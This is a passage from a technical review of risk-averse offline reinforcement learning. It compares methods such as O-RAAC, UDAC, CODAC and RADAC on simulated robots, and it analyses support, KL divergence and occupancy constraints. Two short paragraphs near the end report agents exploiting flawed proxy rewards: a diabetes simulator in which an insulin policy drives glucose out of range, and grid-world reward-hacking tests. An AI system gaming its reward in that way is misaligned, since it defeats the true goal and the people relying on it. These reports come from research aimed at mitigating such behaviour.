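The variance error must matter far more than the shape of the distribution. With 12 chances of a fine, the standard deviation of the return is 25 × √(12 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 34.6. The 0.1-CVaR of a Gaussian lies 1.755 standard deviations below its mean, which gives 80 − 1.755 × 34.6 ≈ 19. The true value is about 16, so a Gaussian with the right variance would be off by only 3 points and still be far below the 48 that RAAC achieved. For fast driving to score above 48, WCPG would have to estimate the standard deviation at less than about 18, roughly half its true value. Either it made an error of that size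 or its training converged on fast driving for some other reason.

### Simulated robots with random penalties

The main offline tests use D4RL, a public collection of recorded data, and three simulated legged robots called Half-Cheetah, Walker and Hopper. An expert dataset comes from a fully trained agent, and a medium dataset from one trained to about half the expert's return. The original tasks contain no chance events, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added a penalty that occurs with probability 0.1 at each step the robot spends in a risky condition.

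- **Half-Cheetah** risks 70 points when it runs faster than 4 (medium data) or 10 (expert data). Episodes last 200 steps.
- **Walker** risks 30 points when its body tilts by more than 0.5 radians. Episodes last up to 500 steps and end early if the tilt reaches twice that angle.
- **Hopper** risks 50 points when it tilts by more than 0.1 radians, with the same rules for ending an episode.

The table gives the 0.1-CVaR followed by the mean. The risk-neutral version keeps the reference policy and the distributional critic but trains the correction to improve the mean.

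| Data | O-RAAC | Risk-neutral version | Imitation only | No reference (RAAC) | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 214 / 331 | 66 / 341 | 10 / 354 | −55 / −52 | 9 / 344 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 595 / 1,180 | 556 / 1,010 | 260 / 754 | 3 / 30 | 100 / 727 |
| Walker, medium | 751 / 1,282 | 31 / 308 | −84 / 425 | 55 / 92 | −56 / 727 |
| Walker, expert | 1,172 / 2,006 | 773 / 1,870 | 345 / 1,217 | 54 / 83 | 1,028 / 1,894 |
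| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,482 | 1,008 / 1,098 | 727 / 1,081 | 71 / 113 | 674 / 1,068 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 | 606 / 783 | 774 / 1,116 | 474 / 475 | 827 / 1,211 |

The risk-averse agent without a reference policy, which drove the car safely, fails on every robot. Its best result is on expert Hopper data, where it stays upright for all 500 steps but its mean return is about a third of O-RAAC's, probably because it barely moves. Imitation alone does better than this agent on most of the datasets but reproduces the risky behavior in the data.

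The risk-neutral version of O-RAAC is the most useful comparison because it differs mainly in its objective. Risk-averse training raised the 0.1-CVaR by 374 to 720 points on Walker and Hopper, and by 148 on medium Half-Cheetah data. On expert Half-Cheetah data the gain was only 39, much less than the standard deviations across seeds (191 and 263), so risk aversion made no clear difference there. The expert mostly ran above the speed limit, and the penalties lowered the average return enough for the risk-neutral agent to slow down too.

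O-RAAC improves on both the tail and the mean of the recorded behaviour on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, medium Half-Cheetah, the tail rises from 9 to 214 while the mean falls from 344 to 331, a drop well within the variation between seeds. The trade-off is clearer against BEAR, a risk-neutral method that also stays near the data. On medium Hopper data, BEAR has a mean of 1,575 and a 0.1-CVaR of 1,252, while O-RAAC's mean is 93 points lower and its 0.1-CVaR is 164 points higher.

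The penalties help to explain why the mean and the tail so often improve together. In Half-Cheetah, each step above the limit loses 7 points on average, and a robot that spent all 200 steps above it would receive an average of 20 penalties, totaling 1,400 points. Because penalties can be this frequent, avoiding them can improve the mean as well as the tail. In the car task, a step above the limit loses only 5 points on average and each step saved gains 10, so speeding gives the best mean.

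Falling also limits return, because Walker and Hopper stop collecting reward when they fall. On expert Hopper data, O-RAAC lasts 494 steps on average and the risk-neutral version 268. Armengol Urpí and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain O-RAAC's higher return, since pure imitation lasts 498 steps on the same task and still earns less than O-RAAC. They also observed that the risk-neutral agent left Hopper's risky range and overshot to the far side, where the critic had too little data to judge actions well.

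The comparison with recorded behaviour is inexact because the datasets didn't mark where episodes began and ended. Armengol Urpí and colleagues instead cut the record into chunks of 200 or 500 steps and computed the return of each chunk. A chunk can continue past a fall into the next attempt, whereas a tested agent's episode ends when it falls, so the comparison may overstate how well the recorded behaviour performed. On expert Walker data, O-RAAC's 0.1-CVaR is 827 points above that of pure imitation but only 144 above that of the recorded behaviour. Much of the correction's apparent benefit there comes from making up for imitation that performs worse than the behaviour it copies.

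Training on the measure used in the test wasn't always best. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also trained O-RAAC on the less pessimistic 0.25-CVaR. On Half-Cheetah, this gave a higher 0.1-CVaR than training on the 0.1-CVaR itself (252 against 214 on medium data and 695 against 595 on expert data), though the differences are not large relative to the variation between seeds. On Walker and Hopper, it gave a much lower 0.1-CVaR.

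### How large a correction worked best

Armengol Urpí and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with different values of Φ and found that 0.05 to 0.5 worked best. Tail performance was poor near 0, where the agent only imitates, and near 1, where they attribute it to the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. They note that this agrees with what Fujimoto and colleagues found for BCQ.

Each motor command in these robots runs from −1 to 1. A Φ of 0.05 therefore lets the correction shift a command by up to 2.5% of its range in either direction, and a Φ of 0.5 by up to 25%. The main experiments used 0.25 on five of the datasets and 0.5 on medium Half-Cheetah data. These values worked reasonably well for most tasks but were not the best for each one.

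Chen and colleagues reported the same range for UDAC and used the same settings. Their result is weak evidence that the range carries over to other methods, because UDAC keeps O-RAAC's formula and they tested it on the same robots.

The tenfold spread in good values of Φ is a practical problem because the researchers found those values by running finished agents in the simulator, which a designer limited to recorded data can't do. They tuned Φ for return rather than deriving it from how far an action can safely move.

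### UDAC and CODAC

Chen and colleagues compared UDAC, which uses a diffusion model as its reference, with O-RAAC and CODAC. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduced CODAC. It builds on CQL, a risk-neutral method that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and adds a distributional critic so that the agent can optimise CVaR. Unlike UDAC and O-RAAC, it has no capped correction.

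The next table uses the same robots and penalties as before and again gives the 0.1-CVaR followed by the mean.

| Data | O-RAAC | CODAC | CQL | UDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 214 / 331 | −41 / 338 | −15 / 33 | 276 / 417 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 595 / 1,180 | 687 / 1,255 | −207 / −75 | 732 / 1,352 |
| Walker, medium | 663 / 1,134 | 1,159 / 1,537 | 1,244 / 1,524 | 1,368 / 1,602 |
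| Walker, expert | 1,172 / 2,006 | 1,298 / 2,102 | 1,301 / 2,018 | 1,398 / 2,198 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416 / 1,482 | 976 / 1,014 | 1,344 / 1,524 | 1,502 / 1,602 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 | 990 / 1,398 | 1,289 / 1,402 | 1,302 / 1,502 |

UDAC has the highest mean and tail returns in every row. Its lead over the next-best method is sometimes small. On expert Hopper data, for example, it leads CQL by 13 points, with standard deviations of about 30. Most of the O-RAAC figures match the published ones, including the standard deviations, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them. If so, any differences in code and in the choice of the final agent also affect the comparison.

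CQL has a better 0.1-CVaR than O-RAAC on Walker and on expert Hopper data, even though it has no risk-averse objective. Chen and colleagues suggest that CQL benefits from learning the full distribution of returns, but standard CQL learns only the mean. A simpler explanation is that a robot that runs well and seldom falls does well even in its worst episodes, so both competence and caution can raise the 0.1-CVaR.

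A third set of columns in the same comparison covers mixed data, but most of its entries are impossible as labelled. For example, O-RAAC on Half-Cheetah has a 0.1-CVaR of 307 and a mean of 119, but the average of the worst tenth of returns can't exceed the average of all returns. Swapped headings would explain most of these entries but not all, so the mixed-data results are unreliable.

When Chen and colleagues switched UDAC back to a VAE, its 0.1-CVaR fell from 1,368 to 689 on medium Walker data and from 1,302 to 1,022 on expert Hopper data. On the other datasets it fell by 55 to 121 points. The VAE version scored close to O-RAAC on most of the datasets, as expected, since the two agents have nearly the same design.

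They also ran standard D4RL tests without penalties, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. On medium-expert data, which combine the medium and expert recordings, UDAC scored 94 to 114 and O-RAAC scored 18 to 28. O-RAAC's weakness on mixed recordings therefore seems to extend beyond tail risk.

#### Navigation around a risky region

Ma and colleagues designed two navigation tasks in which the direct route to a goal passes through a penalized region. The agent is a moving point in Risky PointMass and a simulated four-legged robot in Risky Ant. The offline data are the full training history of an agent that learned online for 100 episodes in PointMass and 5,000 in Ant. Chen and colleagues ran 100 test episodes and counted every time step inside the region as a violation.

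| Agent | PointMass 0.1-CVaR | PointMass violations | Ant 0.1-CVaR | Ant violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC | −64.1 | 138.7 | −1,247.2 | 1,196.1 |
| CODAC | −14.7 | 0 | −686.6 | 347.8 |
| UDAC | −12.4 | 0 | −598.5 | 291.5 |
| UDAC with a VAE | −15.9 | 0 | −589.3 | 321.8 |
| UDAC, risk-neutral | −55.2 | 99 | −759.6 | 592.9 |

UDAC avoids the region completely in PointMass, and Chen and colleagues stress that the training data contain no such behaviour. CODAC also has zero violations there. In Ant, UDAC spends 291.5 steps in the region, or about three per episode if the count covers all 100 episodes.

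The risk-neutral row is good evidence for the risk-averse objective. With the rest of the method unchanged, optimising CVaR instead of the mean removes all 99 violations in PointMass and halves them in Ant. It also raises the average return, from −9.4 to −5.8 in PointMass and from −580.7 to −392.5 in Ant, so a risk-neutral agent that had learned its own objective well would have avoided the region more too.

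The evidence for the diffusion model is weaker here. When a VAE replaces it, UDAC still has no violations in PointMass, and its tail in Ant is slightly better. O-RAAC, which also combines a VAE with a capped correction, has 138.7 violations in PointMass, so something other than the diffusion model must account for most of the gap between UDAC and O-RAAC. UDAC also uses a different base algorithm, soft actor-critic, and a different critic network.

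### The re-runs in RAMAC

Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, reran several of these methods and obtained a very different ranking. Their agent, RADAC, trains a single diffusion model on an imitation loss and a CVaR loss together, without a separate correction. A revised version, which appeared at ICML 2026, includes UDAC under the name ORAAC-Diffusion, which often scored below plain O-RAAC.

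One of their comparisons uses a fixed checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved at a set point in training) and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It leaves out ORAAC-Diffusion. Each cell again gives the 0.1-CVaR, then the mean. FlowQL, in the fifth column, is a risk-neutral agent that generates actions with a model related to the diffusion model. Medium-replay data contain the whole learning history of a half-trained agent, including its early mistakes.

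| Data | O-RAAC | CODAC | CQL | FlowQL | RADAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 3,693 / 4,106 | −1 / 0 | −2 / −1 | 4,025 / 4,695 | 4,668 / 5,659 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 205 / 663 | −35 / 28 | −73 / −10 | 448 / 2,458 | 323 / 2,760 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 401 / 660 | −78 / 32 | −66 / 43 | 78 / 394 | 967 / 1,513 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 162 / 316 | −1 / 0 | −40 / −39 | 568 / 1,910 | 1,401 / 2,675 |
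| Walker, medium-replay | −359 / 160 | −37 / 26 | −95 / −15 | −30 / 647 | −310 / 384 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | −180 / −30 | −105 / 4 | −130 / 2 | −33 / 448 | −87 / 454 |

CODAC and CQL get almost no return here, although Chen and colleagues found them strong on Walker and Hopper. O-RAAC does well on the medium-expert Half-Cheetah data but badly on all the replay data. FlowQL has better tail returns than RADAC in three of the six rows, although it is not risk-averse.

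The datasets explain part of the disagreement. The earlier comparisons used data from one agent at a time, while both kinds of data here mix behaviour of different quality. A VAE trained on mixed data may generate actions that fall between two good behaviours and match neither, and a small correction can't always fix them. Fukazawa and colleagues give this as a reason for O-RAAC's poor results.

CODAC and CQL collapsed only when a second group tested them with mixed data and penalties together. Neither factor alone can explain the collapse. In tests without penalties, Chen and colleagues report scores of 105 to 112 for both methods on mixed (medium-expert) Hopper and Walker data, which is at least expert level. Both methods also coped with the penalties on single-agent Hopper and Walker data.

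Uneven tuning probably contributed to these results. Fukazawa and colleagues used the published settings for O-RAAC and CODAC and the defaults for CQL, but they tried five settings of FlowQL on each task and kept the best, usually by 0.1-CVaR. They also adjusted RADAC. An agent that averages about 0 on Half-Cheetah over 1,000 steps has probably learned to stand still, which avoids every penalty. Fukazawa and colleagues regard this as typical of conservative critics, but it could equally be a training failure that better settings would fix.

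Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for UDAC's low scores, because four values of Φ between 0.1 and 0.6 were tried for it on each task, while O-RAAC was given no such search. A better generative model therefore probably does not reliably improve a bounded perturbation, as the results for UDAC with a VAE in Ant already suggested.

Results also depend on episode length and the choice of checkpoint. The main RAMAC tests use episodes of 200 or 500 steps, like O-RAAC's, but halve the penalty probability on Half-Cheetah to 0.05. In the 2025 version of those tests, RADAC had a 0.1-CVaR of 145 on medium-replay Walker data and a better tail than FlowQL on five of the six datasets. With the fixed checkpoint and longer episodes, RADAC's 0.1-CVaR on the Walker data is −310, with a standard error of 247. Both conditions changed at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

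One entry shows how much such figures can change between versions. In the 2025 version, with a fixed checkpoint, RADAC had a 0.1-CVaR of −1,095 and a mean of −765 on medium-expert Hopper data. In the 2026 version, these figures are 967 and 1,513, while the results for every other combination of agent and dataset in that comparison are unchanged.

Fukazawa and colleagues also removed each of RADAC's two losses in turn, using three seeds and the shorter episodes. On medium-replay Half-Cheetah data, the agent reached a 0.1-CVaR of 270 with the imitation loss alone and 341 with the CVaR loss added. Adding the CVaR loss had a larger effect on medium-replay Walker data, where it raised the 0.1-CVaR from −96 to 128 but lowered the mean from 617 to 586. With the CVaR loss alone, the agent failed on both tasks. This matches the O-RAAC results, which also showed that a risk-averse objective needs something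 to keep the agent near the data, such as a cap on a correction or an imitation loss.

### Limits of the benchmarks

The added penalties test only dangers that appear often in the data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found that most of the recorded behaviour lay in the risky region, which favours the method because the critic has many penalties to learn from. None of the robot tests shows what the correction would do if a cautious behaviour policy had left no penalties in the data. The researchers also chose the thresholds at which danger begins, which a real operator cannot do, and raised Half-Cheetah's limit from 4 to 10 for the faster expert data.

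Choosing the final agent by its test results is a more serious departure from offline learning. During training, Armengol Urpí and colleagues ran the current policy for 20 episodes every 100 gradient steps on Half-Cheetah and every 500 on the other robots. They kept the version with the best CVaR and then scored it on 100 new episodes for each of five seeds. Using new episodes keeps the luck that helped a version get selected from inflating its final score. But the selection required hundreds of trial runs, including runs of bad policies, which a hospital or a car maker can't allow. Selecting by CVaR may also understate the mean returns of the risk-neutral methods, because the version with the best CVaR may not have the best mean.

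The tail estimates rest on few episodes. In O-RAAC's tests, the worst tenth of 100 episodes is 10 episodes per seed. Fukazawa and colleagues used 50 episodes in total, so their worst tenth is five. A failure that occurs in one episode in 50 has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 episodes, and a one-in-a-thousand failure has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 500. These tests can rank agents by how they perform in bad but fairly common episodes, but they provide little information about the rare accidents that motivate risk aversion.

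Newer work has not settled the ranking. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* counts only a few works on risk-averse offline learning, with O-RAAC as the first. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated inventory task instead of robots, with data that mix a trained expert's decisions with random ones. Its method, DDAC, beat CODAC on both the mean and the 0.1-CVaR over 10 seeds, with both methods tuned. That comparison does not include a bounded perturbation. The tests of O-RAAC, UDAC and RADAC all took place in simulators, where a fall only lowers the agent's score.

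## What it means to stay close to the reference

The agents that did well in these tests all had something to hold them near their data, but not in the same sense. O-RAAC limits how far each action can move, while RADAC's imitation loss discourages actions that the data make unlikely. An agent can be close to its reference in at least four ways:

- Each of its actions lies within a distance Φ of the action the reference proposed.
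- It takes only actions in the support, meaning actions that the reference (or the recorded data) covers with non-zero probability in that state.
- It chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as the reference.
- It spends its time in nearly the same states as the reference.

O-RAAC guarantees only the limit on distance, and the rest do not follow from it.

### Distance, support and probability

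Two standard measures compare the probabilities that two policies give to actions. For action distributions p and q, the total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(a) − q(a)| da.

This equals the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) da.

KL(p ‖ q) is 0 when p and q are the same, and infinite when something possible under p has zero probability under q. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) can be very different.

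Suppose the reference always drives at 1.2 and the correction slows it to 1.0. The shift is 0.2, which a Φ of 0.25 allows. But the event "the speed is 1.0" has probability 0 under the reference and 1 under the agent, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Speeding up to 3.0 would give the same two values, because neither measure depends on how far apart the two actions are.

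Noise changes this. If both speeds carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the two distributions overlap, and a shift of size Δ gives

KL = Δ²/(2σ²).

With σ = 0.1, the shift from 1.2 to 1.0 has a KL divergence of 0.04/0.02 = 2 and a total variation distance of about 0.68. With σ = 0.2 these fall to 0.5 and 0.38, and with σ = 0.02 the KL divergence is 50. The correction is the same each time, so one can't infer much about the KL divergence from a cap on the correction's size without knowing how noisy the reference is. The KL divergence also depends on the number of action components. For a robot with six motors, shifting every motor command by 0.25 with σ = 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 6 × 0.0625/0.02 = 18.75.

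The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Reference | Agent | Largest shift | In the reference's support? | TV | KL(agent ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.2 | Always 1.0 | 0.2 | No | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1.2 with noise of 0.1 | 1.0 with noise of 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.68 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 1.2 | 1.2 on 99% of trips, 3.0 on 1% | 1.8 | No | 0.01 | Infinite | 0.01 |
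| 1.2 on 99% of trips, 0.9 on 1% | Always 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.99 | 4.6 | Infinite |

An agent that drives at 3.0 on one trip in a hundred is very close to its reference in total variation, even though that trip may be a disaster. The mixture policies of Luo and colleagues are close in this sense when their weight w(s) is small. The agent that always drives at 0.9 never leaves the support, but it always chooses a speed that makes up only 1% of the record. If the noise is Gaussian, every speed has some probability, so staying inside the support is no restriction. In practice, researchers have to decide how rare an action must be to count as outside the data.

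### The leakage argument

Fukazawa and colleagues use the difference between distance and support to criticise designs like O-RAAC. They define the safety margin of a proposal b as its distance from the nearest action outside the reference's support. Every correction the cap allows keeps the action within the support if the margin is larger than Φ, but some allowed corrections move it outside if the margin is smaller.

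Suppose the reference's speeds fill the range from 1.0 to 1.3. A proposal of 1.2 has a margin of 0.1. The largest margin is 0.15, for a proposal of 1.15, so no proposal meets the condition if Φ is above 0.15. But the agent needs a Φ of at least 0.2 to slow from 1.2 to 1.0, which is also a familiar speed. A designer who chose Φ to satisfy the margin condition would therefore rule out the correction that makes the agent safe.

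The condition is harder to meet with several motors, because Fukazawa and colleagues measure the correction by its straight-line length, whereas O-RAAC caps each component separately. With six motors and Φ = 0.25, a correction can be as long as 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61.

Whether a small change keeps an action within the support also depends on the support's shape. If a recorded controller always moved two motors together, its actions form a thin strip, and a small change to one motor alone moves the action off the strip. On a thin ring, a small change can move the action either outside the ring or into the hole. O-RAAC trains its correction to increase the critic's estimate of CVaR, which may well push actions off the strip.

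Their Lemma 4.1 turns this into a lower bound. It assumes that

- some proposal lies in the support,
- a region A of positive volume lies within Φ of that proposal but outside the support, and
- the agent's policy has a probability density of at least c > 0 everywhere in A.

The probability that the agent acts outside the support is then at least c times the volume of A. For example, a density of 0.5 over a region of volume 0.1 gives a probability of at least 5%. The proof integrates the density over A.

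The lemma's last premise assumes that the policy puts probability outside the support, which is already most of the conclusion. The lemma does not show that training causes this. A correction of zero is always allowed, and with an accurate critic the best correction may lead to an action inside the support. Fukazawa and colleagues themselves describe the lemma as conditional. It does show that a cap on the correction does not, by itself, train the policy to remove the probability it puts outside the support.

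### The toy bandit

A test of whether the leak occurs uses a problem with one decision and a two-dimensional action. Of 10,000 recorded actions, 80% lie on a ring of radius 0.9 that extends about 0.04 to either side. The rest cluster around the origin with a standard deviation of 0.1. A ring action earns 9 on average before penalties but has a 5% chance of losing 40. A central action earns about 5 and has no penalty. The ring therefore has the higher mean, 7 against 5, but its 0.1-CVaR is about −11, against 4.5 for the centre, so a risk-averse agent should choose the centre.

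No action on such a thin ring has a margin much above 0.04, so even a Φ of 0.05, the smallest value that worked well for O-RAAC on the robots, breaks the condition. In the experiment, O-RAAC put many of its actions in the empty gap between the ring and the centre. Replacing the VAE with a diffusion model or a flow model (a related kind of generator) did not prevent this. The VAE already puts some actions in the gap when it only imitates, but the diffusion model on its own reproduces both groups well, so the correction must have caused most of the actions in the gap when the diffusion model was the reference. As Fukazawa and colleagues gave the correction more weight, some actions jumped to distant corners of the action space.

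After about 200 rounds of training, RADAC still favoured the ring because its critic had not yet learned how bad the rare penalties were. It chose fewer actions on the ring between 400 and 800 rounds, and by 950 most were near the centre.

The bandit is also difficult for O-RAAC because most proposals are far from the safe actions, a problem that has little to do with thin support. From the point (0.9, 0), a correction with Φ = 0.5 can move the action only as far as (0.4, 0), four standard deviations from the centre. O-RAAC draws a single proposal, which falls on the ring four times in five, and an agent that tries to reach the centre from there may have to stop in the gap. BCQ would probably do better because its critic chooses among several candidates, and ten proposals include a central one 89% of the time.

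### Penalising the deployed policy

RAMAC's single network turns the state and some random noise directly into an action, and its loss is

imitation loss − η × CVaR,

where η sets how much the tail counts. RADAC's diffusion model has five denoising steps, and the gradient of the CVaR term runs back through all five. O-RAAC's imitation loss, by contrast, trains only the VAE. Within the cap, nothing penalises the correction for reaching an action unlike any in the data. RAMAC applies the penalty to the actions the agent really takes, though it sets no hard limit on how far they can move.

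Lemma 4.2 gives the reason to expect this to work. Write β for the behaviour policy and π for the agent's policy. In any state,

probability that π acts outside the support of β ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(β ‖ π)).

The proof is short. Let m be the probability that π stays inside the support, and let π′ be π rescaled so that its probabilities inside the support add up to 1. Inside the support π equals m times π′, so

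KL(β ‖ π) = KL(β ‖ π′) − ln m.

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so −ln m is at most KL(β ‖ π), and m is at least exp(−KL(β ‖ π)).

The bound is exact for an agent that copies β on 99% of its actions and otherwise does something β never does. Its KL divergence is −ln 0.99, which gives a bound of 1%. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows. With a KL divergence of 0.5, up to 39% of actions can fall outside the support, and with a divergence of 2, up to 86% can.

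It can also be far too pessimistic, because this direction of the KL divergence penalises an agent for giving up recorded habits, including bad ones. On the toy bandit the agent ought to abandon the ring, which holds 80% of the data. Suppose it takes central actions 99% of the time and ring actions 1% of the time, and otherwise keeps the shape of each group. Then

KL(β ‖ π) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.99) ≈ 3.2,

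and the lemma allows up to 96% of actions outside the support, although this agent takes none. So Lemma 4.2 cannot explain RADAC's success on the bandit.

The method also departs from the lemma. For a network that gives explicit probabilities, the usual imitation loss is the average of −ln π(a | s) over the data, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant. Diffusion models do not readily give such probabilities, so RADAC instead minimises the error in predicting the noise added to recorded actions, which is only a proxy for the KL divergence. Fukazawa and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on measurements for the practical claim. They also state that their theory gives no guarantee for a finite dataset.

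### How often the agents leave their data

The measurements use the medium-expert recordings of the three simulated robots. For each state an agent visits, the main detector finds the 10 most similar recorded states and compares the agent's action with the actions taken in them. It flags the agent's action if the distance to the nearest of those actions is more than three times the typical distance within the data.

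Two other detectors use states and actions together. The local outlier factor flags points in much sparser regions than their neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector fits a single Gaussian to the data and flags anything farther from its centre than 95% of the recorded points. The table gives the percentage of actions flagged by the nearest-action detector, the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis detector, in that order.

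| Robot | RADAC | O-RAAC | O-RAAC with a diffusion reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1.2 / 0.4 / 2.1 | 29.3 / 13.3 / 19.1 | 35.4 / 3.3 / 30.3 |
| Walker | 1.0 / 0.6 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 7.0 / 7.8 | 18.5 / 16.2 / 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1.2 / 0.4 / 5.6 | 11.6 / 36.7 / 18.4 | 22.7 / 39.6 / 15.2 |

RADAC has the lowest rate in every comparison, which is fairly strong evidence that its actions look more like the data. The sizes of the other rates are much less certain. O-RAAC's rate on Hopper is 12% with one detector and 37% with another, and whether a diffusion reference makes it better or worse on Half-Cheetah also depends on the detector. The averages cover three seeds, and the diffusion version's 35% on Half-Cheetah has a standard deviation of 26 points. O-RAAC ran at its published settings, so the rates do not show how much a smaller Φ would have helped.

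RADAC's own losses give a cleaner comparison, this time on the medium-replay data. On Walker, the nearest-action detector flagged 0.5% of actions as unfamiliar with both losses, 0.5% with imitation alone and 63% with CVaR alone. On Half-Cheetah the figures were 2.1%, 2.4% and 13%. Adding the CVaR term to the imitation loss therefore barely changed the share of actions flagged.

Leaving the data does not always do visible harm. The main detector flagged O-RAAC's actions as outside the data most often on Half-Cheetah, where O-RAAC's tail return also came closest to RADAC's. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result for CQL, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. On a simulated task with two cubes, the strength of pessimism that best kept actions near the data did not necessarily solve the task most often.

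### A repair for the older design

A correction can also learn where the data are. In *SPAR*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) add a learned correction to a frozen imitation policy's actions, but they do not train their main version by gradient ascent on the critic. They agree with Fukazawa and colleagues that a frozen reference alone doesn't stop the correction from drifting off the support of the data.

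The method computes the difference between each recorded action and the action the imitation would have taken, and trains a VAE to produce similar differences. It then samples several candidate corrections from the VAE, weights them by the critic's cautious estimate of how much each would help, and trains the VAE toward the highly weighted ones. In use, the agent applies a correction only if the critic predicts an improvement of more than about 1%. Otherwise it acts exactly as the imitation would.

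Zhao and colleagues support this with a geometric argument. If the familiar corrections form a smooth surface with curvature κ, any point on the straight line between two corrections a distance ℓ apart is at most about κℓ²/8 from the surface. A step along the critic's gradient can move off the surface by a distance proportional to the step's length. On a ring of radius 0.9, the line between two points 0.3 apart is at most about 0.013 from the ring. The argument works only for nearby points, since the midpoint between two opposite points on the ring is its centre, 0.9 from the ring.

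SPAR was tested on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The 95th percentile of the distance from the agent's actions to the data, divided by the same percentile for the data itself, was 0.98 for SPAR and 6.32 for a version that trained a generative correction by gradient. Staying close to the data hardly affected the best scores on this task, which were 76.2 and 74.1, but it mattered a great deal in a large maze, where the scores were 71.0 and 35.0. SPAR maximises the average return, and nobody appears to have combined its way of learning corrections with a CVaR objective.

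### Familiar actions, unfamiliar states

An agent that takes only familiar actions can still end up in unfamiliar states, because small differences add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy sets the insulin dose, and its reward counts the cost of insulin. It learns to give slightly less than the reference would. Its doses look normal, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

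Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that an agent spends on each state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A simple case shows how far the occupancy can move. Suppose an agent copies its reference except that at each step it has a 1% chance of taking an action that leads permanently into a region the reference never enters. Until then, the total variation distance between their actions is only 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the agent's discounted share of time in the new region is

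1 − 0.01/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.50.

There is also an upper limit on how much state visits can change. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) proves that if an environment's transition probabilities change by at most ε in total variation, the absolute differences in how often a policy visits each state sum to at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The same limit applies when the policy changes and the environment stays fixed, because changing the action probabilities by ε changes the transition probabilities by at most ε. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 198ε. The sum can never exceed 2, so the limit guarantees nothing once the change per step is slightly above 1%. For O-RAAC the limit is useless unless the reference is very noisy, because without noise, shifting an action by any fixed amount gives a total variation distance of 1.

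A designer can penalise differences in occupancy directly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in simulators where the agent learns from a flawed reward, which is a different problem from missing data. In the diabetes task, the reference scored −72.6 (in thousands) on the true reward, and an agent trained without any penalty scored −599. The best agent with a penalty on differences in actions scored −73.4, and the best with a penalty on differences in occupancy scored −47.6. In a traffic simulator, the scores were much closer, at −1.29 with the action penalty and −1.15 with the occupancy penalty. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer could not do because they would not have the true reward.

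Their best penalty in both tasks used the χ² divergence instead of KL. The χ² divergence grows faster when the agent behaves in ways that are unusual for the reference. If the agent reaches a situation 100 times as often as the reference does, that situation counts as 99 in the average that defines χ², but only as ln 100 ≈ 4.6 in the average that defines KL.

Keeping a policy close to the reference in the states it visits also has limits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes tests in small grid worlds with a frozen safe policy, a policy that exploited a flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty for departing from the safe policy's states had to be weak enough to permit the good policy's changes but strong enough to outweigh the extra reward from exploitation. In many cases, no strength met both conditions.

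#### A filter on states

BCQ and similar methods check whether an action is familiar in a given state, but not whether the state is familiar. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) explain why this fails in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. If a state appears once in the record, the one action taken there has an estimated probability of 1, so it passes any test of familiarity even though its estimated value rests on a single sample. In one of their small test problems, older methods found the best policy less often as the record grew, because rare events began to appear and the methods relied on them. They recovered only when the record was very large.

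The remedy is to estimate how often each state and action occur together. Where the estimate falls below a threshold b, the critic's training target counts the future return as zero. To add this to BCQ, Liu and colleagues trained another VAE on the recorded states to score how typical each one is. If the next state in an update is among the least typical 2%, the target leaves out the return after it.

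They tested the filter on Hopper with 100,000 recorded steps from a near-optimal policy that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. Plain BCQ learned a policy better than imitation, but its performance collapsed as training continued. BCQ with the filter did not collapse. The two agents differed only in the filter, so the result is good evidence that rare states caused the collapse, though it comes from one robot and five seeds.

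Zero is a pessimistic value only if returns can't be negative, as Liu and colleagues assume. Returns can be negative in the robot tasks with random penalties, so a risk-averse version of the filter would need a lower value there. It would also have to account for states outside the record. The filter stops the critic from relying on rare recorded states, but it can't mark a state that no recorded step reached.

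### Risk aversion in place of a constraint

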